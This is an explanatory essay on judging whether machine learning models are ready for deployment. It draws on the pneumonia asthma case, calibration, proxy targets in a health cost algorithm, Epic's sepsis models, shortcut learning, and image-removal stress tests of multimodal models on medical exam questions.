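# Using model understanding to decide whether a machine learning system is ready for deployment

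## What a test score tells you before deployment

A machine learning model is a program that makes predictions using a rule it derived from past examples. Hospitals use such models to estimate which patients will get worse, and banks use them to estimate which borrowers will default. Before a model is used in decisions like these, someone has to judge whether it is fit for the purpose, which is called a readiness assessment. The usual evidence is a test score, which measures how well the model's predictions matched what happened in cases it was not trained on. Some assessors also want to understand the model, which means finding out which facts about a case affect its prediction and whether they should. People disagree about how much that understanding adds to a good score. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls a pneumonia project from the 1990s the canonical example.

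### The pneumonia project

In the mid-1990s, researchers at the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University wanted to identify which pneumonia patients could safely recover at home. A model would estimate each patient's risk of dying, and doctors would admit the high-risk patients and send the others home with antibiotics. The team tried many kinds of model and hoped to test one in a clinical trial.

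The most accurate models were neural networks, which pass a patient's data through layers of weighted sums and can contain thousands of adjustable numbers. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that the networks reached an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset. AUC measures how well a model ranks patients by risk, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Logistic regression, an older method that adds up weighted facts about the patient, reached 0.77. The team still left the networks out of the planned trial and chose logistic regression instead.

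The team found the problem in another model it was testing, a list of if-then rules. One rule gave pneumonia patients with a history of asthma a lower risk of death than other patients. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the asthmatic patients in the records did die less often, because hospitals knew they were at high risk and usually put them straight into intensive care. Caruana (2017), in *Interactive Machine Learning via Transparent Modeling*, adds that asthmatics also tend to seek treatment sooner. A hospital that used a model with this pattern to help decide admissions could send home asthmatic patients who needed intensive care.

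The asthma fault alone would not have ruled the networks out, because the team knew several ways to repair it, such as retraining the networks without asthmatic patients or deleting the asthma field from the data. But they had no way to list the other faults. Caruana and colleagues suggest that pregnant women with pneumonia may also have received aggressive care, and that the networks may have learned that pregnancy lowered risk. The logistic regression had learned the asthma pattern too, but a person could find its weight on asthma, set it to zero or make it positive, and then go through the remaining weights the same way.

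This account comes from one of the people who trained the models, writing some twenty years later. Part of it is inference, because nobody directly observed the asthma rule in a neural network. The 2015 paper says the networks had "certainly" learned it, while Caruana's 2017 slides say "probably". But the general worry was on record at the time. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) described the difficulty of inspecting what a trained network has learned, or of adding medical knowledge missing from the data, as a weakness of neural networks. The fear of further faults was also reasonable, since a readable model built on the project's records in 2015 revealed two more suspicious patterns.

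The team also gave up less accuracy than you would expect from the gap between 0.86 and 0.77. *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005) reports the same two figures to three decimals, 0.863 for the best network and 0.774 for logistic regression. It used records of 2,287 patients and predicted severe complications and certain intensive care admissions as well as death. But logistic regression had scored higher, 0.829, with half as much training data, and the researchers thought the way they chose its variables might explain the drop. A set of 35 if-then rules scored 0.851, which was not statistically distinguishable from the network's score. On the project's other dataset, of 14,199 hospital patients, the network led logistic regression by only about 0.02.

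### Accuracy, AUC and calibration

All these scores come from the same procedure. The researchers split their patient records at random, roughly 70% for training and 30% for testing. Training adjusts the model so that its predictions fit the recorded outcomes as closely as possible. The outcome it learns to predict, such as death in hospital, is called its target. The researchers then run the finished model on the test data and compare its predictions with what happened. Testing on held-back records exposes a model that has only memorised its training data.

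The simplest score is accuracy, the share of cases that the model classifies correctly. It can mislead badly when one outcome is rare or one kind of mistake is much worse than the other. For the pneumonia project, Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995), in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*, trained a series of rule-based models and tested them on 4,352 patients, of whom 451 had died. The most accurate model was right 89.9% of the time, but it called nearly everyone low risk, including 422 of the 451 who died. Calling every patient low risk would have been 89.6% accurate. The project's clinicians wanted a model whose low-risk patients had a death rate of about 1%. A model that met this standard placed 1,521 patients in the low-risk group, 15 of whom died, and its accuracy was 44.6%. Most of its errors were survivors whom it had called high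 risk, a mistake that wastes money and hospital beds but seldom leads to a death.

AUC avoids some of this because it depends only on how a model ranks patients. It is the chance that the model gave a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived. The risks themselves can still be wildly wrong. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, describe a model that estimates whether an ovarian tumour is malignant and has an AUC of 0.91. Dividing all its estimates by 100 would leave the AUC at 0.91, but even a woman at extremely high risk would then fall below the threshold for advanced surgery. They conclude that there is no AUC above which a model counts as useful.

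The division by 100 destroys calibration, the match between predicted risks and observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 10 in 100 of the patients it gives a 10% risk go on to have the event. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes a comparison of two models of heart disease risk on the records of 2 million people in the United Kingdom. Their AUCs were almost the same, 0.771 and 0.776. But the model with the higher AUC overestimated risk, and at the usual treatment threshold of 20% it would have selected 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, against 110 for the other. Anyone choosing between the two on AUC alone would have picked the worse one for deciding whom to treat. Yet *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice* (2026), a review of risk scores in heart surgery, notes that surveys of machine learning models across medicine keep finding that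 calibration is the measure researchers most often leave out.

### Why the test data could not show the asthma fault

A careful assessor might report all three scores and still miss the asthma problem. The random split put asthmatic patients in both the training and test data, and all of them had received the care that hospitals then gave asthmatics, so the model was usually right when it predicted that an asthmatic in the test data would survive. Its ranking was good and its risk estimates for asthmatics could be perfectly calibrated, so correcting the fault would, if anything, have lowered the score.

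The test measured how well a model predicts deaths among patients whom doctors had already chosen how to treat, but the project needed to know who would survive if sent home. Cooper and colleagues acknowledged this gap in 1997. Their larger dataset contained only hospital patients, so they had to assume that a patient with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. That assumption fails for asthmatics in intensive care. The ideal data would come from assigning patients to home or hospital at random, but the researchers rejected this as unethical because some severely ill people would end up at home.

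Caruana has since told the North Carolina Medical Journal that every model trained on medical data picks up a few patterns of this kind, which are true in the data but wrong for the intended use. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, sees this kind of mismatch as the common source of the demand for understanding, which arises when the score a model is trained to improve differs from what matters in use.

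Test data can also share simpler defects with the training data. The pneumonia database recorded both normal and missing measurements as zero, in training and test cases alike. A more serious defect is a variable that reveals the answer. *Foot Posture Outweighs Habitual Footwear in Discriminating Concurrent Lower-Limb Pain in Children* (2026) tested a model that predicted whether a child had pain, and deliberately left in a field for the site of the pain, one of whose values was "no pain". The AUC was exactly 1.000, although the same data supported about 0.96 at most. A held-back portion of that survey would contain the same field, so a model that relied on it would still score well.

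External validation, which tests a model on data from a place or period not used in development, catches some of these problems. A model that depends on one hospital's practices should do worse at another hospital. External validation helps less when many hospitals share the practice. The larger pneumonia dataset came from 78 hospitals in 23 American states and still contained the asthma pattern. A test at another hospital that also rushed asthmatics into intensive care would have confirmed the pattern.

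### Interpretable models, explanations and decision systems

The pneumonia team found the asthma rule because one of its models was interpretable, meaning that a person could read the model's structure and check it. Short rule lists are interpretable, and so are regressions with a modest number of weights, but neither type is always interpretable. Lipton points out that a long enough rule list can be harder to follow than a compact neural network, and the project's own work supports his point. The rule-based models in the 1997 study had between 90 and 427 rules each, which is a lot to read carefully, while the one that did so well in 2005 had 35.

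Models are opaque when they are too complex for a person to follow from input to output. Researchers have developed methods for explaining such models after training, called post-hoc explanations. These methods typically fit a second, simpler model that imitates the first and that a person can read. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that such an explanation must be wrong somewhere, because if the imitation matched the original in every respect, the original would be unnecessary. The imitation may also reach the same predictions in a different way. Her example is a model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal history. Both are correlated with race in the data she describes, so an imitation that used race could match many of the predictions and mislead a judge into believing that the original model used race. *In Defense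 of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI*, an article in the Hastings Center Report, argues that even an inexact explanation can improve a clinician's practical understanding of an opaque model and help the clinician make more accurate decisions with it.

Inspecting a model does not show what people will do with its output. A decision system includes the model and the rule, people and procedures that turn a prediction into an action, so the same model can be part of a sound system or a dangerous one. Caruana remarks that the pneumonia model with the asthma pattern left in is a good model for a health insurer. An insurer wants to know what will happen to patients under the care they normally get, and asthmatics normally get intensive care. But a hospital using the prediction to decide whom to admit would be changing that care.

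In the 2005 study, Cooper and colleagues set a threshold on their best network and estimated what would have happened if doctors had followed it. The network would have sent home 394 of the 686 test patients, five of whom had a dire outcome. The doctors sent home 280, also with five dire outcomes. Following the network would have meant 114 fewer admissions and no more dire outcomes, but only if the 132 of its 394 patients who were actually hospitalized would have done equally well at home. Nobody knows whether they would have. The researchers acknowledged this assumption and called their results preliminary. If hospital care prevented a dire outcome for any of the 132, the calculation counts that patient as someone who could safely have stayed at home.

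Researchers disagree about whether people need to understand a model, as well as measure its performance, before deploying it. Some think they do, at least where mistakes can do serious harm. Rudin wants interpretable models for such decisions in place of opaque ones with explanations attached. In his slides, Caruana imagines a model trained on a million patients with an AUC of 0.95, and says it is unsafe to use until a human expert can understand and edit it. London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, argues instead that in medicine, proven good results in actual use can justify deployment even if nobody can say how the model works.

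## Checking that the predicted outcome fits the decision

The pneumonia team wanted to decide which patients could safely stay at home, but it trained its models to predict death in hospital. An assessor can check for this kind of mismatch before examining a model or running a trial, and often before anyone has trained a model. The assessor writes down the decision, the people it affects, the action each output will trigger and the quantity that should guide the decision, then compares that quantity with the model's prediction target.

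*A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston, Kawakami and colleagues, 2022) suggests finding the guiding quantity by imagining an oracle that can answer anything about the future and writing down what you would ask it. In one of the paper's examples, call workers at a child welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. They would ask whether the child will suffer harm or neglect in the next year if the agency takes no further action. The agency's records hold only rough substitutes for the answer. One is whether somebody reports the child again, but this can happen without any harm and is more likely for poor families and families of colour regardless of the true risk. Another is whether the child later goes into care, but the agency sees that outcome only for reports it investigated.

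Social scientists call a measure valid when it closely reflects what its designer intends to measure. Coston and colleagues apply this idea to predictive models, and look for failures in the target, the inputs and the population that the data cover. They put validity ahead of values such as fairness, because it is hard to judge whether a model treats people fairly when it predicts something other than what its users think. They also propose a protocol in which agency staff describe the decision, answer questions about these three areas, and then weigh any gaps against the benefits they expect. The protocol is only an outline, and the researchers warn that completing it would not be enough to justify using a model. They want staff to ask whether a model is appropriate at all, and they criticise checklists that assume it will be released.

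### Outcomes that past treatment has changed

Hospital records show how patients fared under the care they received. For any group of patients, the risk that a model learns is therefore a mixture:

observed risk = share treated × risk if treated + share untreated × risk if untreated

This can reverse a ranking. Suppose treatment means hospital admission, and doctors have been admitting 90% of pneumonia patients with asthma and 50% of the others.

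| Patients | Share admitted | Risk of death if admitted | Risk of death if sent home | Observed risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With asthma | 90% | 5% | 25% | 7% |
| Without asthma | 50% | 8% | 12% | 10% |

The observed risk is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 25% = 7% for asthma patients and 0.5 × 8% + 0.5 × 12% = 10% for the others. A model trained on these records would predict a lower risk for the asthma patients, so a hospital that sent home the patients with the lowest predicted risk would start with them. Compared with the old practice, sending every patient home would raise deaths from 70 to 250 per 1,000 asthma patients, but only from 100 to 120 per 1,000 other patients.

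The reversal depends on how many asthma patients the doctors admitted. With the risks in the table, the observed figure for asthma patients is below 10% only if doctors admit more than three quarters of them. At a hospital that admitted only 60%, the figure would be 13%, and the model would rank asthma patients as the higher-risk group, even though the disease is the same at both hospitals.

To decide whom to admit, the hospital needs to know each patient's risk of dying if sent home or, better, how much admission would reduce that risk. In the invented case, admission cuts the risk by 20 percentage points for asthma patients and by 4 for the others, and both quantities put the asthma patients first. The two rankings can differ in other cases, because a patient who is likely to die even if admitted has a high risk at home but little to gain from admission.

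An insurer, by contrast, needs the mixture to set its prices, as Caruana explains in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (2017), and correcting the model for triage would make the insurer's forecasts worse. But the uncorrected model's forecasts hold only while doctors keep admitting 90% of asthma patients, so they would also fail if hospitals began using that model for triage.

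The invented case gives the risk of treating a patient at home, but real records seldom do, because doctors choose whom to admit. If they sent home only the mildest asthma cases, the death rate among those patients would understate the risk of sending the others home. If they admitted everyone with asthma, the records would contain no asthma patients treated at home. Coston and colleagues explain that a model can estimate the risk under a given action when the training data include every factor that affected both the doctors' choice and the outcome, even if some of those factors are unavailable when the model is used. If nobody recorded an important factor, statisticians can only put bounds on the risk. They can't tell from the records whether such a factor exists, so someone has to ask the doctors how they chose.

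Sometimes the earlier decision hides the outcome completely. Lenders learn who defaults only among applicants they approved, and courts observe rearrests only among defendants they released. Developers commonly train and test models on these cases as if they represented everyone. Coston and colleagues cite earlier work on consumer lending in which a model's disparities between groups looked notably smaller among approved applicants than among all applicants.

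### Proxy targets

When the records do not contain the guiding quantity, developers often train the model on a proxy, a recorded quantity that stands in for it. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines a commercial model that American health systems used to choose patients for care management programmes, which give people with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The health systems wanted to find the patients with the greatest medical needs, but the model predicted what each patient's care would cost.

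Obermeyer and colleagues obtained the model's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically selected patients above the 97th percentile for its programme, and asked primary care doctors to consider those above the 55th. The researchers linked the scores to costs from insurance claims and illness from medical records, so they could check whether Black and White patients with the same score were equally sick.

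At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. These counts depend on patients seeing a doctor to be diagnosed, but the researchers also found more signs of uncontrolled illness among Black patients than among White patients with the same score. They then simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the gap in health closed. This raised the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

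The model was built to predict costs, and according to the slides in SCAN Health Plan's *Dissecting algorithmic bias*, it did so accurately for Black and White patients alike. But Black patients had less access to care, so the health system spent less on them than on equally sick White patients. An assessor who compared predicted with actual costs would have found nothing wrong, even when checking each group separately. Average spending would not have revealed the problem either, because Black patients cost about 12% more per year than White patients, but they had 58% more active chronic conditions.

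One way to check a proxy is to test whether a model trained on it also predicts a related outcome. Coston and colleagues describe a child welfare model trained to predict removal from home. Its developers showed that children with high scores were also more likely to need hospital treatment for an injury, and argued that this made removal a reasonable proxy for harm. Health care cost could pass a similar test as a proxy for health, because sick people's care generally costs more. Researchers found the fault in that proxy only when they compared the health of different groups at the same score.

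Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias* reports that the manufacturer confirmed the bias in data on more than 3.5 million patients. It then worked with the researchers on a new target that combined predicted cost with predicted chronic conditions. This reduced the bias by 86% on one measure, although HealthExec puts the figure at 84%. The programmes are meant for the patients who will benefit most, but benefit is hard to estimate, so health systems assume that the sickest patients have the most to gain. The new target measures sickness better, but it still relies on that assumption without testing it.

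### Inputs that record what staff already suspect

A model that predicts a sensible outcome can still be of little use if its inputs already contain the judgement it is meant to inform. Hospitals have met this problem when predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that contributes to about one in three hospital deaths in the United States. Early treatment saves lives, so staff need to hear about patients whose sepsis they have not yet noticed. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes hospital records software, released a model that recalculated each patient's risk of sepsis several times an hour, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it.

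Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Its AUC was 0.63. It produced alerts for 18% of all patients but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 who developed sepsis. It identified the other 843, but clinicians had given all but 183 of them timely antibiotics anyway.

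Epic had reported a range of 0.76 to 0.83 from three sites. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* later pooled three outside studies and found 0.65. Part of the difference may come from the definition of sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a member of the Michigan team said Epic's analysis was not wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered imprecise and not clinically meaningful.

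Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, then examined the timing. They used 77,582 stays at the same hospital, 3,766 of them with sepsis, and took the highest score from each stay as the model's prediction. They calculated the results three times, each time stopping at an earlier point in the stay. The earliest point was the first order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test, which they treated as the first sign that clinicians suspected sepsis.

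| Predictions counted | AUC | Share of alerted patients who had sepsis | Share of sepsis cases caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Before the first sign of clinical suspicion | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

In 85% of sepsis cases, clinicians had placed one of these orders before the patient met the formal criteria. The model's inputs included antibiotics, so when a doctor suspected sepsis and prescribed them, the score could rise, and a standard test would count that as a successful early prediction.

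Copying the clinicians does not explain the whole fall, because the model also had less data early in a stay. The typical sepsis patient had 22 laboratory and medication orders on record at the first sign of suspicion, compared with 79 when the criteria were met. To separate the two effects, the researchers built a simple model that ignored clinicians' orders and used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits. Its AUC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, while that of Epic's model fell from 0.62 to 0.47. Much of the loss may therefore reflect sparse data and a harder task, and reliance on clinicians' orders may account for some of the rest. Whatever the cause, Epic's model ranked patients no better than chance before clinicians suspected sepsis.

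Epic released a second version in 2022, using a different type of model that each hospital could adjust to its own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 patient encounters in four health systems. The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and fell only slightly, to 0.80 to 0.90, when counting just the predictions made before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis. This is a large improvement on the first version, which more than 100 health care organisations were still using in August 2025. False alarms remain common. At a threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis.

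The new results still depend on what clinicians do. The study counted a patient as having sepsis only if someone had ordered both a culture and antibiotics, so it left out any case that nobody treated. The model was also already producing alerts, and an alert that led a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics could help create the record that later made the alert look correct. The researchers acknowledge this risk, but they found no significant change in sepsis rates after the switch, and the hospitals had already been using alerts from the first version.

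The way researchers count predictions also affects how well a model appears to perform. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, studied the second version in 31,951 hospital stays. Its AUC was 0.86 when they used each patient's highest score before sepsis began, but 0.62 when they counted every score separately. Wong and colleagues also found lower figures when they counted every score, though not as low, at 0.72 to 0.83 over a whole stay. Testing the highest score suits a decision about which patients to put on a watch list, but a nurse deciding whether to act on the current score needs a test that counts every score separately.

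Even the formal onset of sepsis may be the wrong moment to predict. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions based on eight real cases. On average, they wanted to start antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition, which many developers use as the target. A model that gave a warning four hours before that point would, on average, be three hours later than clinicians wanted to start treatment.

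### What reading the model can reveal

Reading a model can expose the effects of past treatment when they produce a pattern that contradicts medical knowledge. The asthma rule was an obvious case, but the project's doctors had to explain it, because they knew how hospitals treated asthmatics. The readable model that Caruana and colleagues built in 2015 also predicted lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. The researchers suspected that these patients had received earlier or more aggressive care, but they wanted further investigation before anyone removed or edited those terms. *The Long Road to Fairer Algorithms* (Kusner and Loftus, 2020) explains that different causes can produce identical data, so more analysis of the same records may not settle such a question.

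Treatment can also distort a model without making it look strange. If doctors in the invented case had admitted 70% of asthma patients, the observed risk for asthma patients would have been 11%, slightly above the 10% for everyone else. A doctor reading the model would see that asthma raised the risk a little, as expected, and might well approve it. But the risk for asthma patients at home would still be 25%, more than twice that of the other patients.

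Reading a model helps even less when its target is a proxy. Every term in a cost model could be a sensible predictor of cost, and the developers' mistake would be choosing cost as a proxy for health. An assessor can find that choice in the documentation, but needs separate data on health to measure the harm.

Some inputs clearly reflect clinicians' suspicions. For example, a sepsis model's inputs might include antibiotics, which a doctor may have prescribed because they suspected sepsis. Laboratory tests are less obvious because their results describe the patient's body, even though doctors order them in response to a concern. Caruana and colleagues found an example in the pneumonia model, which lowered the predicted risk for patients who had no recorded result for blood urea nitrogen, a common blood test. They took it to mean that doctors seldom ordered the test for patients who looked healthy.

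The first Epic model was a logistic regression, the type the pneumonia team had chosen because people could read it. Its weights could have shown how much antibiotics raised the score, but not how often doctors had prescribed them before the alert. Kamran and colleagues needed the times of the antibiotic orders to determine that.

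## Testing whether a high score rests on the right evidence

A model can have the right target and still base its answers on evidence that will be missing in deployment. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a skin lesion model that relied heavily on surgical ink. Doctors had drawn around the lesions they thought were cancerous, so ink was a good sign of cancer in the development images. In deployment, the model would help a doctor decide before anyone had marked the skin. Like the antibiotics in Epic's first sepsis model, the ink reflected a judgement that the model was supposed to inform.

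Researchers call a pattern a shortcut if it predicts the answer in the development data but isn't the evidence the task calls for. A model that relies on one may fail elsewhere. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, gives the example of a model that sorts photographs into waterbirds and landbirds. Waterbirds spend more time on water, so the model can score well by checking the background, but it will then misclassify a landbird in front of a lake. Other shortcuts come from how the data was collected. If all the waterbird pictures came from a photographer who signs her work, the signature would predict the label too. More careful sampling would remove the signature shortcut, but water would still be more common in pictures of waterbirds.

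Whether a pattern counts as a shortcut also depends on the task. Someone sorting the photographs by habitat would want the model to use the background and ignore the bird. But the model receives only pictures and labels, with no explanation of what makes a bird a waterbird, and training rewards whatever predicts the labels. According to the survey, models tend to learn a shortcut when it is easier to learn or less noisy than the intended evidence.

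### Cases where the shortcut and the diagnosis conflict

Suppose a hospital develops a model to detect a disease that half of its scanned patients have. One of its scanners prints a small mark in the corner of each image, and staff send most of the sick patients to that scanner, so the mark matches the diagnosis in 95% of the development cases. At a new hospital, the mark is unrelated to the disease and matches the diagnosis in 50% of cases.

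A model that used only the mark would score 95% on the first hospital's test data and 50% at the new hospital, no better than chance. A model that used the lesion might score 85% at both. An assessor who saw only the first hospital's scores would pick the model that used the mark.

But the first hospital's own test data can expose the problem. In 50 of 1,000 test cases, the mark and the diagnosis conflict because a sick patient has no mark or a healthy patient has one.

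| Model | Right in the 950 cases where the mark agrees | Right in the 50 cases where it conflicts | Score on all 1,000 | Score at the new hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses only the mark | 950 | 0 | 95% | 50% |
| Uses only the lesion | about 807 | about 43 | 85% | 85% |

The model that uses the mark gets every conflicting case wrong, but these cases are only 5% of the total, so its overall score still looks excellent.

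Even a model that could read lesions would learn to favour the mark if trained on these data. If errors in the two signals are independent, the signals disagree in 18.5% of cases, and the mark is right in 77% of those, so a model trained to maximise accuracy would learn to follow the mark whenever they disagreed.

The check works only if someone suspects the mark. Staff who know how the hospital assigns patients to scanners might mention it, or a method for explaining opaque models might highlight that corner of the image. The conflicting cases may also be unusual. If the mark were a doctor's ink, they would be the cases the doctor misjudged, and a sound model might also make more errors on them. With only 50 cases, a model that is right 85% of the time could easily get anywhere from 37 to 47 right by chance. Difficult cases and chance could explain a score of 35, but not a score of zero.

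If there are too few conflicting cases, an assessor can make more by erasing the mark from some scans and adding it to others. The predictions should stay the same because the lesions have not changed.

### Models with equal scores that behave differently

In the invented case, the mark was more predictive than the lesion in the development data, so any well-trained model would probably use it. D'Amour and colleagues describe another cause of failure, which they call underspecification. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many different models with equally good test scores. They compare it to a set of equations with more unknowns than equations, where many solutions fit equally well.

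In the invented case, suppose the mark agrees with the diagnosis in only 85% of the development cases. A model that uses the mark and a model that uses the lesion would then both score 85%. Training might produce either, and the hospital could not tell from the test score which one it had. At the new hospital, the model that uses the mark would score 50%, while the model that uses the lesion would still score 85%.

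D'Amour and colleagues trained models repeatedly, changing only arbitrary choices such as the random seed, a number that determines the random steps in training. Models with practically the same test score performed differently on stress tests, which change or select the inputs to see whether the output responds as it should. This happened in all four areas they studied: image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records.

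Those systems date from 2020, but comparing retrained models still helps developers choose a remedy. If every retrained model fails a stress test in the same way, the data or the target probably favour the shortcut, and the developers have to change one of them. If some models pass and others fail, the developers can look for ways to favour the ones that pass. The 2020 results suggest that they can do this without losing accuracy on the ordinary test.

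An assessor can run a stress test by scoring some cases separately, as with the 50 conflicting scans, or by using data that differ in a known way, such as images from another scanner. D'Amour and colleagues point out that an average over such data can hide detailed patterns. To find these patterns, they recommend editing individual inputs and comparing the model's outputs before and after.

### Removing and replacing the evidence

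Editing inputs suits large general-purpose models such as OpenAI's GPT-5, because their training data are too vast for anyone to list the possible shortcuts. An assessor can instead remove the evidence a model should need to answer a question, then check whether it still answers correctly.

Gu, Fu and colleagues at Microsoft Research (2025) did this in *The Illusion of Readiness* with six models that accept both text and images. Most of their tests used multiple-choice questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM), which combine a short patient description with one or more medical images. They removed the images, reordered the answers, replaced the wrong answers (distractors) and finally swapped in images that supported a different answer. The table gives the results for GPT-5.

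| Change to the NEJM questions | Number of questions | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the image | 743 | 80.89% | 67.56% |
| Remove the image where clinicians said it was needed | 175 | 66.28% | 37.71% |
| Reorder the answers, without the image | 175 | 37.71% | 32.00% |
| Reorder the answers, with the image | 175 | 66.28% | 70.85% |
| Replace all four distractors, without the image | 175 | 37.71% | 20.00% |
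| Replace all four distractors, with the image | 175 | 66.28% | 90.86% |
| Swap in an image that supports another answer | 40 | 83.33% | 51.67% |

The first result is hard to interpret because a good doctor could answer some of these questions from the description alone. GPT-5's score fell even less, by 3.68 points, on questions from the medical journal *JAMA*. But clinicians who rated the question sets judged that most of those questions could be solved from the text, so the small drop reflects the questions more than the model.

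Gu and colleagues selected 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image. Many consist of little more than "What is the diagnosis?" Random guessing among the five answers would get about 35 right, but GPT-5 got 66 right without the images. That is too many to be luck, so something in the wording or the answers helped it. With the images, GPT-5 got 116 right, so they still mattered a great deal.

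Reordering the answers gives weaker evidence. Without images, GPT-5 got 10 fewer questions right after the reordering, and Gu and colleagues take such losses as a sign that models rely on the position of the answers. But with images, it got 8 more right, which they say may be chance. The loss of 10 is about the same size, so it could be chance too.

In *Medmarks*, Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) compared the effect of shuffling answers with the variation between repeated runs. They ran text-only medical questions once with the answers in their original order and twice with them shuffled. On one small question set, Grok 4's best and worst scores were 11 percentage points apart. The gap was only 2 points when they repeated the questions without changing the order, so the order clearly mattered. For GPT-5.1 the gaps were 5 and 3 points, a much smaller difference to attribute to answer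 order. Across the 61 models tested, smaller ones tended to be more sensitive to the order.

Replacing the distractors reveals more. Gu and colleagues took the new distractors from other questions in the same set, so they were usually unrelated to the case. This made the questions much easier when the image was included, but without the image, GPT-5's score fell to exactly the level expected from guessing. If the model had been using clinical clues in the text, irrelevant alternatives should have made the right answer easier to spot. The drop suggests that it had relied on the original set of answers. The questions may have been in its training data, since many are available online, or it may have learned which diagnoses tend to appear together.

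Another version replaced one distractor with "Unknown". A cautious person who couldn't see the image might well choose it, although the scoring would count that as a mistake. Four of the five models tested scored higher with "Unknown" as an option, so they were evidently not using it to abstain. The fifth, OpenAI's o3, scored slightly lower.

For the last test, Gu and colleagues chose 40 questions whose answers depended closely on the image. They replaced each image with one that matched one of the wrong options, making that option correct, and left the text unchanged. GPT-5's score fell by 32 points and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 33. The researchers conclude that the models rely on learned links between particular images and answers, and do not properly combine the image with the text.

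However, the scores also show that GPT-5 was using the images. A model that ignored them would give the same answer to both versions of a question, and no answer is right for both, so its two scores could add up to at most 100%. GPT-5's add up to 135%, so it must have answered both versions correctly for at least 35% of the questions. The older GPT-4o scored 36.67% before the swap and 41.67% after it. A model that never used the images could have produced the same two scores, even though GPT-4o looks the steadiest if you consider only the change.

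Gu and colleagues acknowledge that the new images may have been harder to read. The description might also have fitted the original diagnosis better. If so, a model that kept its first answer was responding to conflicting evidence, perhaps reasonably. Asking clinicians to answer both versions would help settle this. If their scores also fell by 30 points, we could learn little about the models from the drop.

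### What a good score without images can mean

Even when people select questions that seem to need an image, the text may contain enough legitimate evidence to answer them. In *Are Large Vision Language Models Truly Grounded in Medical Images?*, Felizzi, Riccomi and colleagues (2025) chose 60 such questions from an Italian medical exam and replaced the images with blanks. One question described a 73-year-old man who had several similar growths, including a rough, brown, clearly bordered one that was getting larger. Without the image, GPT-4o correctly identified it as a seborrheic keratosis, a harmless growth. Using the description is ordinary medical reasoning, but a model that relies on the text may make mistakes when the image contradicts it.

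Over all 60 questions, Gemini 2.0's score fell by only 2.4 points, from 83.7% to 81.3%, while GPT-4o's fell by 27.9 points, from 83.2% to 55.3%. Felizzi and colleagues take this as evidence that GPT-4o depended most on the images. They also report that much of its drop came from refusals to answer, which counted as mistakes. GPT-4o also refused to answer on Gu and colleagues' 175 questions, where it scored 3.4%, far below chance. A hospital would usually want a model to refuse to interpret a missing image, so an assessor needs to count refusals separately from wrong answers.

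Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues ran a broader version of the test at Stanford (*Mirage*, 2026). They gave four leading models questions from six benchmarks, three of them medical, with and without the images or video frames. Without the visual input, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average. The figure ranged from 60% to 99% across benchmarks, with the medical ones towards the top.

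These percentages are not adjusted for guessing. One of the benchmarks consists of yes-or-no questions about radiology images. A model that scored 70% with the images and guessed at random without them would keep 71% of its accuracy. On a set of microscopy questions with five possible answers, GPT-5.1 scored 61.5% with images and 43.8% without, so it also kept 71%. If guessing would score 20%, the model kept 57% of its above-chance accuracy, which is still a lot for a test meant to measure how well a model reads images.

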